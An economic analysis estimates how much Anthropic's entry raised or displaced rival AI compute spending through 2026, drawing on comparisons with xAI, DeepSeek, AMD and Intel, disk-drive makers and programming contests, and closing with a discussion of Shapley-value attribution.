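Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI, and others might have bought no AI at all.

Most of Anthropic's growth in 2026 can't have come from customers leaving OpenAI. Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by about $56 billion, more than twice what OpenAI was earning at the start. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled over the same months. By You and Bye's calculation, the two companies' combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in about eight months, a faster rate than in either of the previous two years. They suggest that coding agents had become good enough for many more people to pay for, around the time Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025.

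But OpenAI may have lost customers who had never bought from it. *No More Side Quests* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports an analysis of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, which found that 73% went to Anthropic and about 27% to OpenAI. None of these companies switched from OpenAI, but if Anthropic hadn't existed, many of them would still have needed a coding tool just as much, and OpenAI sold one.

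Early in 2026, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was earning a little over $1 billion a year, compared with about $2.5 billion for Claude Code, according to Fudan University. Codex's weekly users roughly quadrupled between January and March, to more than two million, and reached three million in April. This suggests that OpenAI could have served much of the market within months if Anthropic hadn't existed. But OpenAI improved Codex while its managers were telling staff to catch up with Anthropic, and it had been willing to delay its agents as recently as December. Without Anthropic, the market for coding agents would probably have grown later, and perhaps more slowly.

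The autumn of 2026 looks more like competition for the same customers. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's sales stalled because customers didn't spend more. Its new model, GPT-6.2, had a poor reception, and one early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. OpenAI also lost customers to companies other than Anthropic, and Google's new model, Neon, was gaining users.

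If Anthropic mainly attracted customers who would not otherwise have bought AI, OpenAI lost little revenue and learned that the market was larger than it had thought. It then had the money and a reason to buy more compute, which raises r. If Anthropic mainly took customers that OpenAI would have had, OpenAI had fewer customers to serve and less money, which raises d. OpenAI might still have spent more to win them back, but it would have had to borrow or raise the money.

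The estimate of d, the drop in rivals' compute spending as a share of Anthropic's, depends heavily on how much of the lost revenue rivals would have spent on compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and had $17 billion of revenue, or about 58 cents of compute per dollar of sales. Suppose that 40% of the revenue, $6.8 billion, would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. If OpenAI had also spent 58 cents of each dollar on compute, Anthropic reduced OpenAI's compute spending by about $4 billion, and d is 0.4. If OpenAI would have added only the chips needed to serve those customers, at 25 cents per dollar of sales, the reduction is $1.7 billion and d is 0.17.

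The lower figure seems more realistic for 2026, because OpenAI's spending wasn't closely tied to its revenue. Adding either figure to the chips that Anthropic took from rivals would count part of the displacement twice, because OpenAI would have needed some of those chips to serve these customers if Anthropic hadn't.

### Other reasons for OpenAI to spend more

OpenAI was expanding quickly before Anthropic became a serious threat. Its capacity tripled in 2024 and roughly tripled again in 2025. Reaching 30 gigawatts by 2030 requires slower growth, about 74% a year, so there is no break in the trend for Anthropic to explain.

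ChatGPT accounts for much of that growth. According to CTech, it had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, most of whom paid nothing but still needed compute. In September OpenAI was still "very short" of compute (非常不足), according to 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, which cites a New York Times report. A company that can't serve its existing users has good reason to rent more chips even if it has no competitors.

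OpenAI also expects larger models and more experiments to produce better AI, and it would expect this even if Anthropic didn't exist. Competition may make the same improvement more valuable, since a company that falls behind can lose customers to its rivals, but Google would have created much of that pressure by the end of 2025 anyway.

Chinese competition seems less important for the increase in OpenAI's budget. Asplund names ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, among the companies OpenAI left AI video to. Competition from ByteDance may have made it easier for OpenAI to close Sora, but closing Sora freed chips rather than requiring more.

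The most interesting explanation is that OpenAI raised its estimate of the whole market. In February it forecast revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. In its July presentation the forecast was $350 billion, 25% higher. Its compute forecast also rose by 25%, from $600 billion to $750 billion. Contest theory predicts this pattern, because in a Tullock contest every firm's spending grows in proportion to the prize. (The $856 billion figure would break the pattern, with compute rising by 43%.)

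Anthropic could have caused some of that change, since Claude Code did more than any other product to show how much businesses would pay for coding agents. OpenAI's managers called it a wake-up call. But they could also see the number of Codex users multiplying, and OpenAI's 2026 revenue was heading for $35 billion instead of $30 billion. They would have learned about the market without Anthropic, though probably later.

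### How much to attribute to Anthropic

None of OpenAI's known decisions meets all four conditions. The decisions most clearly linked to Anthropic, the March change of focus and the closing of Sora, moved resources within OpenAI. The July forecast probably raised total spending, but OpenAI had other good reasons for it. An estimate therefore has to assume what share of the July increase Anthropic caused.

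Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026 and expects to incur another $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, for a total of about $470 billion. The table shows OpenAI's induced spending, based on the $150 billion increase, divided by that total.

| Share of the increase caused by Anthropic | Induced spending ($ billion) | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
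| A quarter | 37.5 | 0.08 |
| Half | 75 | 0.16 |
| All | 150 | 0.32 |

A share of a quarter to a half seems plausible if Anthropic mainly revealed the demand for coding agents some months early. The share would be lower if OpenAI would have discovered that demand just as soon from Codex. Starting from $665 billion instead of $600 billion would reduce every value of r in the table by a little over two-fifths. Anthropic may also spend more than it has committed, which would lower r further.

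A different calculation, for 2026, gives a similar result. If half of the $25 billion that OpenAI spent beyond its earlier forecast was for compute, and Anthropic caused a quarter to a half of that, then Anthropic induced between $3 billion and $6 billion of compute spending. Anthropic's own compute bill for the year is likely to be about $29 billion, so r is between 0.11 and 0.22. Both calculations use the same guess about Anthropic's share, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

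Both calculations start from OpenAI's plans from early 2026, when it was already competing with Anthropic. Around that time, Epoch AI published a forecast that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by mid-2026. If OpenAI had already enlarged its plans because it expected this, the calculations leave out that part of its response. A reasonable range for r from OpenAI is therefore 0 to 0.3, with 0.1 to 0.2 most likely.

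## Comparing with other entrants, in AI and elsewhere

The estimate that OpenAI spent 10 to 20 cents more for each dollar Anthropic spent depends on a guess about how much of OpenAI's July increase Anthropic caused. We can't check that guess directly because we can't observe the past five years without Anthropic. But other companies have joined the AI race, and economists have studied competition in older industries, where the data are much better. Those cases can show how strongly rivals usually react to an entrant, and whether an entrant can reduce its rivals' spending by more than it spends itself.

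### How alike the cases are

A case is more informative about Anthropic if the entrant was about as large relative to its industry, the competition was about as close, and the funding came from similar sources. An entrant that buys very little can't push up the price of chips, so it displaces little spending that way. A leader with more than half of the market has more reason to fight back than one of five similar firms. And an entrant funded by investors doesn't reduce its rivals' revenue the way one with many customers can.

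| Entrant | Size | Rivals | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021–2026 | Tiny at first, about 7% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025 | Several, none with most of the compute | Investors, then customers |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Small | Google well ahead | Microsoft |
| OpenAI after ChatGPT | Under a tenth of the world's AI compute until 2025 | Google much larger | Investors, then customers |
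| xAI, from 2023 | About 4% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025 | Several | Investors |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Very small | Several, all much larger | A hedge fund |
| AMD, 1993–2004 | About a quarter of Intel's research budget | Intel, usually ahead | Customers |
| One more disk-drive maker, 1996–2016 | Similar to the others | Between three and a dozen | Customers |
| One more programmer in a software contest | One of 15 to 20 | Mixed in skill | The programmer's own effort |

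None of these cases matches Anthropic in every column. The AI cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the entrants that caused alarm. Journalists have little to report about a start-up that spent a few hundred million dollars without changing anyone else's budget, so the famous cases probably overstate r. The AI cases also aren't independent of each other, since ChatGPT's success helped xAI and Anthropic raise money.

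### Entrants that changed what rivals expected

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had dismissed AI laboratories' work while they were competing at games. Then Google used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft took about six months to train its own version of one of them, BERT-large, even with Google's design to follow. Scott was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

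Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the finance chief, and said the email explained "why I want us to do this". Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* links the exchange to Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Confino (2024) goes further and credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's AI investment, but Nadella's wording suggests he already wanted the deal and was glad to have the reasons written down.

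This is much better evidence than anything available on OpenAI's response to Anthropic, because it includes a date, a stated reason and a named competitor. Its main weakness is that the email doesn't show whether the billion dollars was new money or came out of another AI project. The public version is also heavily redacted, so Scott may have given other reasons.

Microsoft's billion paid for OpenAI's own computing, so it belongs in E and doesn't count as spending that OpenAI induced. The email bears mostly on d, here the share of that money Microsoft would have spent on AI anyway. Scott wrote that Microsoft's core deep-learning teams were very small and would need time to learn how to work at a larger scale, even as the company started to give them more resources. Microsoft would therefore have spent some of the money on its own teams, but probably not all of it, and not as quickly. If it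 would have spent $400 million of the billion on them, d was 0.4. Nadella also expected the deal to make Microsoft's infrastructure staff deliver, and any data centres they built for Microsoft's own models as a result would count towards r.

The obvious parallel is Amazon's investment in Anthropic in 2023. If Amazon was as worried about Microsoft as Microsoft had been about Google, it too may have paid for AI work that it couldn't have done well by itself. The main difference is that Amazon could have considered several start-ups as partners, while Scott named only OpenAI and two Google laboratories. Amazon's money would therefore have been more likely to go to another developer if Anthropic hadn't existed, which makes d higher.

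ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had a much larger effect. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, within four months, and in April 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Those moves show that Google was alarmed, but a company can hurry a product and reorganise its staff without spending more.

Nvidia's sales of AI products are better evidence that total spending rose. Epoch AI reports that they more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew by about 70% a year. OpenAI can't have bought most of those chips. It had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. Even the larger figure was only about 7% or 8% of the world's total, if that total tripled during 2025, as Epoch AI estimates.

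r can be high even if an entrant causes only a small part of others' spending. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and everyone else about 14.3 million. If ChatGPT was responsible for only a tenth of the others' chips, it added about 0.8 of a chip elsewhere for each one OpenAI used. If it was responsible for half, it added about 4. Companies would have found uses for language models eventually, and Nvidia was selling a better chip by 2023, so a tenth may be more accurate than half. But sales jumped so suddenly that it is hard to believe ChatGPT had no effect.

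In contest theory, competitors spend more when they think the prize is larger, which explains how a buyer as small as OpenAI could raise the whole industry's spending. ChatGPT's success led other companies to believe that the prize was far larger than they had thought. Anthropic may have had a similar effect with coding agents in 2026, but its rivals already knew that people would pay for AI, so they had less to learn from its success.

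The growth rates support this distinction. Hyperscalers' capex grew by about 70% in 2025, and in the spring of 2026 they were planning for similar growth that year, so Anthropic's surge didn't produce a jump like the one in 2023. This counts against an r as large as ChatGPT's but doesn't rule out an r of 0.2, whose effect would be too small to see in a total of that size. Shortages of memory chips and electricity could also have kept companies from building as much as they wanted.

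In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with OpenAI's best on reasoning problems. DeepSeek had already reported very low training costs for the underlying model, which seemed to show that frontier AI could be built with far fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January. Some investors evidently expected d to be enormous, with a cheap newcomer leading everyone else to cancel data centres.

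Hyperscalers' capex grew 70% in 2025, so DeepSeek did not cause their spending to collapse. The companies may have concluded that cheaper AI would attract more use, or they may have already signed their contracts. DeepSeek could still have reduced spending by a smaller amount, since capex could have grown 75% without it.

Dividing by the entrant's spending doesn't work well for a company that spends this little. Suppose the entrant spends $1 billion, everyone else plans to spend $400 billion, and the entrant changes those plans by 1%. The change is $4 billion, so r or d is 4, depending on the direction. A change too small to detect therefore produces a ratio that looks large. For entrants with small budgets, it makes more sense to estimate the change in dollars than to calculate the ratio.

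DeepSeek also gives away its models' weights, the numbers needed to run them, so other companies can run the models on their own chips. That spending appears in no frontier developer's compute bill. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to its models, so the cost of its customers' use appears almost entirely in its own bill and its cloud partners' accounts.

### A data centre that changed hands

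Elon Musk's xAI is closer to Anthropic in size, and its history shows why the length of the period matters. It built its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days, according to *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel While xAI Rents Out Its Castle* (2026). If that speed had pushed OpenAI into buying more compute, OpenAI's capacity should have grown faster, but it roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI may have needed the threat to keep up that pace, but the figures show no sign of it.

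Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts of power, first served xAI and then, from 2026, its tenant Anthropic. An estimate that stopped in 2025 would have left out Anthropic's use of the site.

Suppose an entrant spends $10 billion on a data centre that lasts five years, uses it for two, and then rents it to a rival for three. If a cloud company would otherwise have built $6 billion of capacity for that rival, the entrant's early spending replaces that later construction, so d is zero over the first two years but 0.6 over all five.

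The shortage of 2026 makes the real d lower than in this example. Anthropic needed chips within weeks, and no supplier could have built an equivalent data centre in that time. Without xAI's Colossus 1, Anthropic would have had to outbid other users for existing chips or turn customers away. Colossus 1 therefore added to the computing capacity the industry could use in 2026, even though xAI had built it for another purpose.

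Anthropic may also get more computing out of the machines than xAI did. An internal memo reportedly put the utilisation of xAI's processors at 11%, against an industry average of 35% to 45%. *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel While xAI Rents Out Its Castle* treats this as evidence that xAI had built more than it needed. But an industry average that low suggests that utilisation here means useful work as a share of a processor's theoretical maximum, in which case inefficient software could be as much to blame as idle machines. At 40% utilisation, Anthropic would do 3.6 times as much computing on the same hardware, without anyone buying more chips.

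The rent could also add to r, because xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, more than twice all the compute it used at the end of 2025. But Musk was aiming for a million processors before Anthropic became a tenant, so the rent may only have made an existing plan easier to pay for.

Anthropic is less likely to end up with a spare data centre, because it rents most of its hardware and has struggled to serve its existing customers. But its contracts for the 2030s carry the same risk. If its growth slows, some of the capacity that Amazon and Google are building for it could go to OpenAI, and Anthropic's commitments would have funded OpenAI's expansion.

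### Contests where chance decides the number of rivals

In the AI cases, nobody knows what the other companies would have done without the entrant. Software contests come much closer to an experiment. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder, which holds regular programming competitions. TopCoder divides the entrants into virtual rooms of no more than 20 people. Everyone gets the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, but competes mainly against the others in their room.

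Some people register and don't turn up, which leaves some rooms with 15 competitors and others with 20. The no-shows don't know who their opponents would have been or what the problems are, so the differences in room size are close to random. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for the competitors' previous ratings. They had 9,661 observations, each for one room and one problem.

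Each additional competitor lowered the average score by 4.63 points, from a typical average of about 283. The best score in the room fell by only 0.88, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With more competitors, each had less reason to try hard, but there were more chances for someone to find an excellent solution.

The scores give a rough estimate of d − r. With 18 people already in a room, a newcomer lowers their combined score by 18 × 4.63 = 83 points and scores about 279, so d − r is about 83/279, or 0.3. The table gives the same calculation for problems that TopCoder assigned to a single field, such as geometry, and for those that combined several, using the same typical score for both.

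| | All problems | One field | Several fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the average score | −4.63 | −8.07 | −2.32 |
| Change in the best score | −0.88 | −5.46 | +2.19 |
| Implied d − r | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

In a Tullock contest, the existing competitors would cut their combined effort by 0.94 of whatever the nineteenth competitor put in. The programmers cut theirs by far less. One reason may be that they cared about their ratings and reputations as well as the prizes, and a good score improves a rating even if somebody else wins. AI developers are in a similar position, because the company with the second-best model still has customers.

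Scores are an imperfect measure of effort, however. If the last bit of effort adds only a few points, effort must have fallen by more than scores did, and 0.3 is too low. Scores could also have fallen because more opponents found more errors in each other's programs, but scores from before the error-finding stage fell by almost the same amount.

When a problem had a standard solution, extra competition discouraged people more, and even the best result got worse. When nobody knew which approach would work, extra competition discouraged people less, and the best result improved. Research on frontier models is probably more like the second kind of problem, although buying more chips to train a larger version of a known design is more like the first.

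The strongest competitors may react differently from everyone else. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory in which every contestant tries less hard when more people enter. Some highly skilled contestants may try harder because they expect their strongest opponent to be better. Boudreau and colleagues instead found that scores near the top of the distribution fell the most, by 9.39 points at the 90th percentile, though they warn that the scoring system could be responsible.

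The contests differ from Anthropic's case mainly because people competed with concentration, not money, for a fixed 75 minutes. Nobody could borrow to work harder or bid up the price of something everybody needed. The other contestants also learn nothing about the value of winning when an ordinary programmer enters. The contests therefore show how rivals respond to worse odds when everything else stays the same. That is useful, but it leaves out scarce chips, which raise d, and news about the market, which can raise r.

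### Intel without AMD

Research budgets are large in the market for computer processors, unlike in the software contests. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates what Intel would have done between 1993 and 2004 if AMD had never existed. The two companies sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. AMD was usually behind, and its research budget was about a quarter of Intel's.

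History contains no period without AMD to compare with, so Goettler and Gordon built a model of the market. In every quarter, each company sets a price and decides how much to invest in research. A company that invests x has a probability of

**ax/(1 + ax)**

of making its processor one step faster, where a step is 20% and a measures how efficient its research is. The value of a is higher for a company that is behind, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Customers then compare the new processors with the ones they own, and decide whether to upgrade now or wait.

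Goettler and Gordon adjusted the model's unknown values, such as how much customers care about speed, until its prices, market shares, research budgets and rates of improvement resembled the real ones. Then they removed AMD and ran the model again. In this version, processors improved 4.2% faster, but prices were 50% higher, so customers were worse off by $12 billion a year despite the better products.

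Intel would innovate even without a rival because its old processors compete with its new ones. Processors don't wear out, and 82% of the computers bought in 2004 replaced an older machine. Intel could sell to those buyers only by offering something noticeably better. Without AMD, it could also charge more for each upgrade, which would make research more profitable.

Goettler and Gordon give average industry investment as $830 million a quarter with AMD and $1,672 million without it. These figures are easy to misread as showing that AMD cut the industry's research budget in half. If AMD's budget was 25% of Intel's, Intel would have spent about $664 million and AMD $166 million. Intel would then have cut its spending by about $6 for each dollar AMD spent.

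That reading conflicts with the model's formula. With Intel alone, an investment of $1,672 million gave a 62.4% chance of improvement in a quarter, so a must be about 0.001 when x is in millions of dollars. At that efficiency, Intel would have had only a 45% chance if it had spent the entire $830 million. But with AMD present, the industry's best processor improved in 59.9% of quarters. AMD can't have made up the difference, since a company that is behind doesn't advance the frontier when it catches up. Intel must have been spending about $1.5 billion, so the $830 million is almost certainly an average per company.

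| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best processor improves in a quarter | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| Reported investment ($ million a quarter) | 830 | 1,672 |
| Combined investment if $830 million is per company ($ million a quarter) | 1,660 | 1,672 |

AMD's research spending then replaced its rival's nearly dollar for dollar, with d − r very close to 1, so total research spending was almost the same as it would have been without AMD. This is the clearest example of such replacement.

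A stronger AMD would have displaced even more of Intel's investment. Goettler and Gordon also simulated Intel competing against an exact copy of itself. Read the same way, the results imply that each company would invest $652 million, about $1.3 billion together. Each dollar the copy spends lowers Intel's investment by about $1.56, because fierce price competition leaves both companies with less to gain from a better product.

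Three features of the AI market make it doubtful that Anthropic had the same effect, though one of them is ambiguous. The AI market is growing much faster. In the model, two companies innovate more than one if new customers arrive fast enough, because a monopolist can sell to newcomers without improving its product. AI customers also seem to care a lot about quality. In the model, competition leads to more innovation when buyers value quality highly and aren't very sensitive to price, which fits companies that pay premium prices for coding agents.

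The effect of durability is ambiguous. Someone who pays for AI by the month doesn't own an old model that a new one has to beat, so a monopolist would have less reason to improve. But when Goettler and Gordon made processors wear out faster in their model, innovation fell even more with two companies than with one, because being slightly better than a rival is worth less to each buyer when products don't last.

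### From a dozen disk-drive makers to three

AMD's entry raised the number of companies from one to two, while Anthropic joined several existing developers. The hard-disk industry is a closer match in the number of competitors. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) studied that industry from 1996 to 2016, as mergers and failures reduced the number of manufacturers from about a dozen to three.

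They inferred each manufacturer's production costs from its market share, assuming that companies with lower costs sell more. They then inferred the cost of innovating, merging and entering from how often companies did each. For example, if manufacturers rarely innovate when it would bring in large profits, innovation must be expensive. With these costs, they could simulate the industry under different merger rules.

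In their summary for LSE's business blog, Igami and Uetake explain that the incentive to innovate rises with competition at first, then levels off at about four or five companies. A strong company with many rivals is barely affected by one more, while a weak one is likely to leave the market anyway and has little reason to invest. For a fifth or sixth competitor, this implies that d and r are about equal, so the existing companies spend about as much as before and the total grows by roughly what the newcomer spends.

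The simulation results below, from slides by Igami and Uetake (2019), make it possible to check this. The last column divides the total number of innovations by the average number of companies.

| Regulator blocks mergers once this many companies remain | Average number of companies | Innovations | Innovations per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.80 | 45.5 | 7.8 |
| 3 (the usual rule) | 6.24 | 48.8 | 7.8 |
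| 6 | 6.46 | 50.5 | 7.8 |

Stricter rules keep more companies in the industry, and the number of innovations rises in proportion. Between the first row and the last, the average number of companies increases by 0.66 and the others innovate almost exactly as much as before, so d − r is less than 0.05. In a Tullock contest, it would be 0.76 for the sixth competitor. The number of innovations is only a rough measure of spending, because in the model an advance at the frontier costs nearly twice as much as catching up, and the mix of the two could change with the rules.

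*Welfare Gains from Product and Process Innovations* (Igami, Kusaka and colleagues, 2024), a later study of another industry, found the change at the same point. It simulated every possible merger among seven major makers of flat-panel displays. Some mergers increased the incentive to innovate, but most reduced it once five or fewer companies were left. Adding a competitor to an industry that small should therefore make r larger than d.

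Both studies are about losing an established company, and gaining a new one may not have the opposite effect. Hardly any companies entered the disk-drive industry in these years, and the simulations produce less than a tenth of an entrant under the usual rule, so they contain almost no direct information about entry. Disk drives were also nearly identical products in a mature market, whereas AI models differ and their market is growing very quickly. The manufacturers in the model choose only whether to pay for one more innovation, while an AI developer can double or halve its budget.

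Part of the contrast with Intel comes from how the economists treated old products. Disk drives also last for years, but Igami and Uetake left competition from past sales out of their model because people replaced their computers to get better software and processors, not better drives. Their model therefore lacks the force that made Intel innovate so much without a rival.

The number of competitors probably matters more. Without AMD, Intel would have had a monopoly and its prices would have been 50% higher. Losing that much profit on every sale gives a company a strong reason to cut research. Anthropic's rivals already competed with each other, so most of them would have had to keep their prices down even without Anthropic. Anthropic is unlikely to have displaced its rivals' spending dollar for dollar, as AMD did Intel's, unless it cost them a similar share of their profits.

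## Combining the tests into an estimate

The tests of capital, chips and rivals' decisions suggest that Anthropic raised the industry's total spending. The formula E(1 − d + r) combines them into an estimate, but only E comes from published accounts. The values of d and r are judgements, so the results below are only illustrative.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives close to $40 billion a year for E, based on Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

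### Choosing d and r

Based on the tests, perhaps 6–25% of the capital Anthropic raised would otherwise have gone to competitors, as would a third to a half of the chips it used in 2026. OpenAI also spent about 17 cents less on compute for each dollar Anthropic spent, because it lost customers to Anthropic.

Adding these shares would count some displacement up to three times, since Anthropic may have taken the money, the chips and the customers for the same OpenAI data centre. The combined d is therefore at least the largest share, about 0.4, and less than the sum.

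If the three kinds of competition were independent, with middle values of 0.15, 0.4 and 0.17, the combined d would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.83, or 0.58. But they overlap more than independence implies, because a company with fewer customers also needs fewer chips. The share for chips also overstates the displacement in dollars, since rivals that gave up chips paid more for some of those they kept. So 0.4 seems a better central value for d than 0.6.

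The evidence on OpenAI pointed to an r of 0.1–0.2, and Google and Meta had little reason to add much to that. The table uses 0.15 in its central case and shows three other cases.

| Case | d | r | Net effect ($ billion a year) | Change in others' spending ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-full displacement | 0.9 | 0 | +4 | −36 |
| Heavy displacement | 0.6 | 0.1 | +20 | −20 |
| Central | 0.4 | 0.15 | +30 | −10 |
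| Strong response | 0.25 | 0.3 | +42 | +2 |

Displacement would be nearly full only if, without Anthropic, cloud companies would have built the same data centres and other frontier developers would have rented almost all of Anthropic's share. That is hard to believe, because the other four main developers were on course to get only about 41% of the new chips that didn't go to Anthropic. AMD displaced Intel's research spending almost completely, but Intel would have had a monopoly without AMD, whereas Anthropic has several competitors.

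Heavy displacement is easier to defend. In April 2026 Axios concluded that even record capex wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In such a shortage, most of the extra chips one buyer gets would otherwise have gone to another. If that other buyer was usually OpenAI, d could reach 0.6.

The strong response assumes that Anthropic caused a large expansion by suppliers and nearly all of OpenAI's July increase. The nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres shows that suppliers could raise money to expand. They still needed time to build, so a d of 0.25 is more plausible for 2028 than for 2026.

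In the central case, d − r is 0.25. That is close to the 0.3 from the software contests, above the disk-drive makers' figure of nearly zero, and well below the 0.69 that contest theory gives for the fifth of five equal firms.

### The same calculation for 2023

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. A buyer that small barely raises the price of chips or capital, but d can still be as large as it would be for a large buyer. The slight price rise affects every other buyer, and their small cuts in purchases can add up to the same fraction of the new buyer's purchase.

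The source of the money matters more. Without Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn, who led its first funding round, might well have spent his money outside AI, while Amazon was more likely to have backed another developer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Amazon's investment at $8.0 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, between 2023 and 2025. But Amazon agreed to the first notes only in September 2023, so other money must have paid for much of that year's compute. If investors like Amazon paid a third of the compute bill, at 50 cents of displacement per dollar, and investors like Tallinn paid the rest, at 10 cents, d was about 0.23.

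The value of r is much less certain. OpenAI probably spent about $2.3 billion on compute in 2023, a third of its 2024 bill. If competition from Anthropic raised that spending by 5%, r was 0.27, but a 20% increase would put r above 1. Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3, so OpenAI may have taken Anthropic more seriously than its budget would suggest. But ChatGPT had just given the whole industry a much bigger reason to spend.

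| Case for 2023 | d | r | Net effect ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-full displacement | 0.9 | 0 | 43 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 433 |
| Strong response | 0.1 | 1 | 823 |

The largest of these effects is about a fifth of the smallest one for 2026. Even with a high r, Anthropic was too small in 2023 to add much to that year's spending.

### How large the effect is

OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all of 2026. Anthropic's comparable bill for the same calendar year is likely to be about $29 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers will spend $770 billion on capex this year.

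| Case | Net effect in 2026 ($ billion) | Compared with OpenAI's bill | Compared with hyperscaler capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-full displacement | 2.9 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Heavy displacement | 14.5 | 29% | 1.9% |
| Central | 21.8 | 44% | 2.8% |
| Strong response | 30.5 | 61% | 4.0% |

An addition of $21.8 billion is large compared with OpenAI's spending, at nearly half the total, but negligible compared with some forecasts of capex.

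The last column also compares rent with the cost of construction, which understates the effect while Anthropic is growing. OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's growth implies about three more gigawatts a year through 2027. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building that capacity costs roughly $115 billion a year.

The displaced share also changes because hyperscaler capex includes chips for everyone, so chips that Anthropic took from companies other than frontier developers now count as displaced. If cloud companies would have built 60% of the capacity anyway, as in the earlier example, Anthropic added about $46 billion of construction a year, or 6% of hyperscaler capex. Some of that construction is in smaller companies' accounts, so the effect on hyperscalers would be lower.

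An effect of that size might not show up in the capex data. In February, Epoch AI projected that hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. Anthropic's surge that spring could still have raised spending despite this close match, because the cloud companies, including Amazon, may already have planned for Anthropic's growth.

### What moves the answer most

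A change of 0.1 in either d or r moves the net effect by $4 billion a year. Because d is more uncertain than r, it matters slightly more, but the choice of comparison world matters more than either. The next table starts from the central case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower result ($ billion) | Higher result ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for Anthropic | 6 (certain) | 30 (none) | 24 |
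| Displaced share, d | 22 (d = 0.6) | 36 (d = 0.25) | 14 |
| Induced spending, r | 24 (r = 0) | 36 (r = 0.3) | 12 |
| Period used for E | 22 (calendar 2026) | 30 (third-quarter rate) | 8 |

In the first row, we assume that the replacement would have spent 80% as much as Anthropic and had the same d and r. Anthropic's existence then accounts for only a fifth of the $30 billion, or $6 billion. With a 30% chance of such a replacement, the expected effect is about $23 billion.

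Even 30% may be too high. Investors had plenty of reasons to back a new frontier developer after ChatGPT's release, yet xAI was the only start-up founded after that release to be among the five main developers at the end of 2025. xAI exists with or without Anthropic, so it can't be Anthropic's replacement. But Anthropic may have taken the staff and money that another start-up would have used, in which case the lack of another start-up is only weak evidence that Anthropic would not have been replaced.

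Errors in d and r can also reinforce each other. If Anthropic's customers were mostly new to AI, d is lower than 0.4 and r is probably higher than 0.15, and both raise the net effect. If most of them would otherwise have bought from OpenAI, both errors run the other way and lower it. A worse chip shortage has mixed effects, since rivals get fewer chips but pay more for each one.

The direction of the net effect is much more certain than its size. With r at 0.15, total spending falls only if d is above 1.15, almost three times its central value. It is less certain whether rivals spent more or less, because their spending rises by $2 billion in the strong-response case.

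### The attribution trap

Suppose two founders start a company that raises industry spending by $10 billion, and neither could have done it alone. Removing either founder removes the whole increase, so each founder's separate effect is $10 billion. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives $20 billion, twice the actual increase.

The Shapley value divides the total without this double counting. Each participant's share is the amount the total rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. With two founders, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10 billion. Each founder is first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so each one's share is $5 billion.

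*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives examples in which the separate effects add up to more than the total, and others in which they add up to less. The table adapts some of these examples to AI.

| Situation | Separate effects ($ billion) | Their sum ($ billion) | Shapley values ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders, both necessary | 10 and 10 | 20 | 5 and 5 |
| A start-up and two cloud companies, either of which could fund it | 10, 0 and 0 | 10 | 6.7, 1.7 and 1.7 |
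| Two start-ups, either of which would have had the whole effect alone | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 and 5 |

In the second row, the start-up adds $10 billion unless it arrives first, as it does in two of the six orders. A cloud company adds $10 billion only if it arrives second, after the start-up, which happens in one of the six orders.

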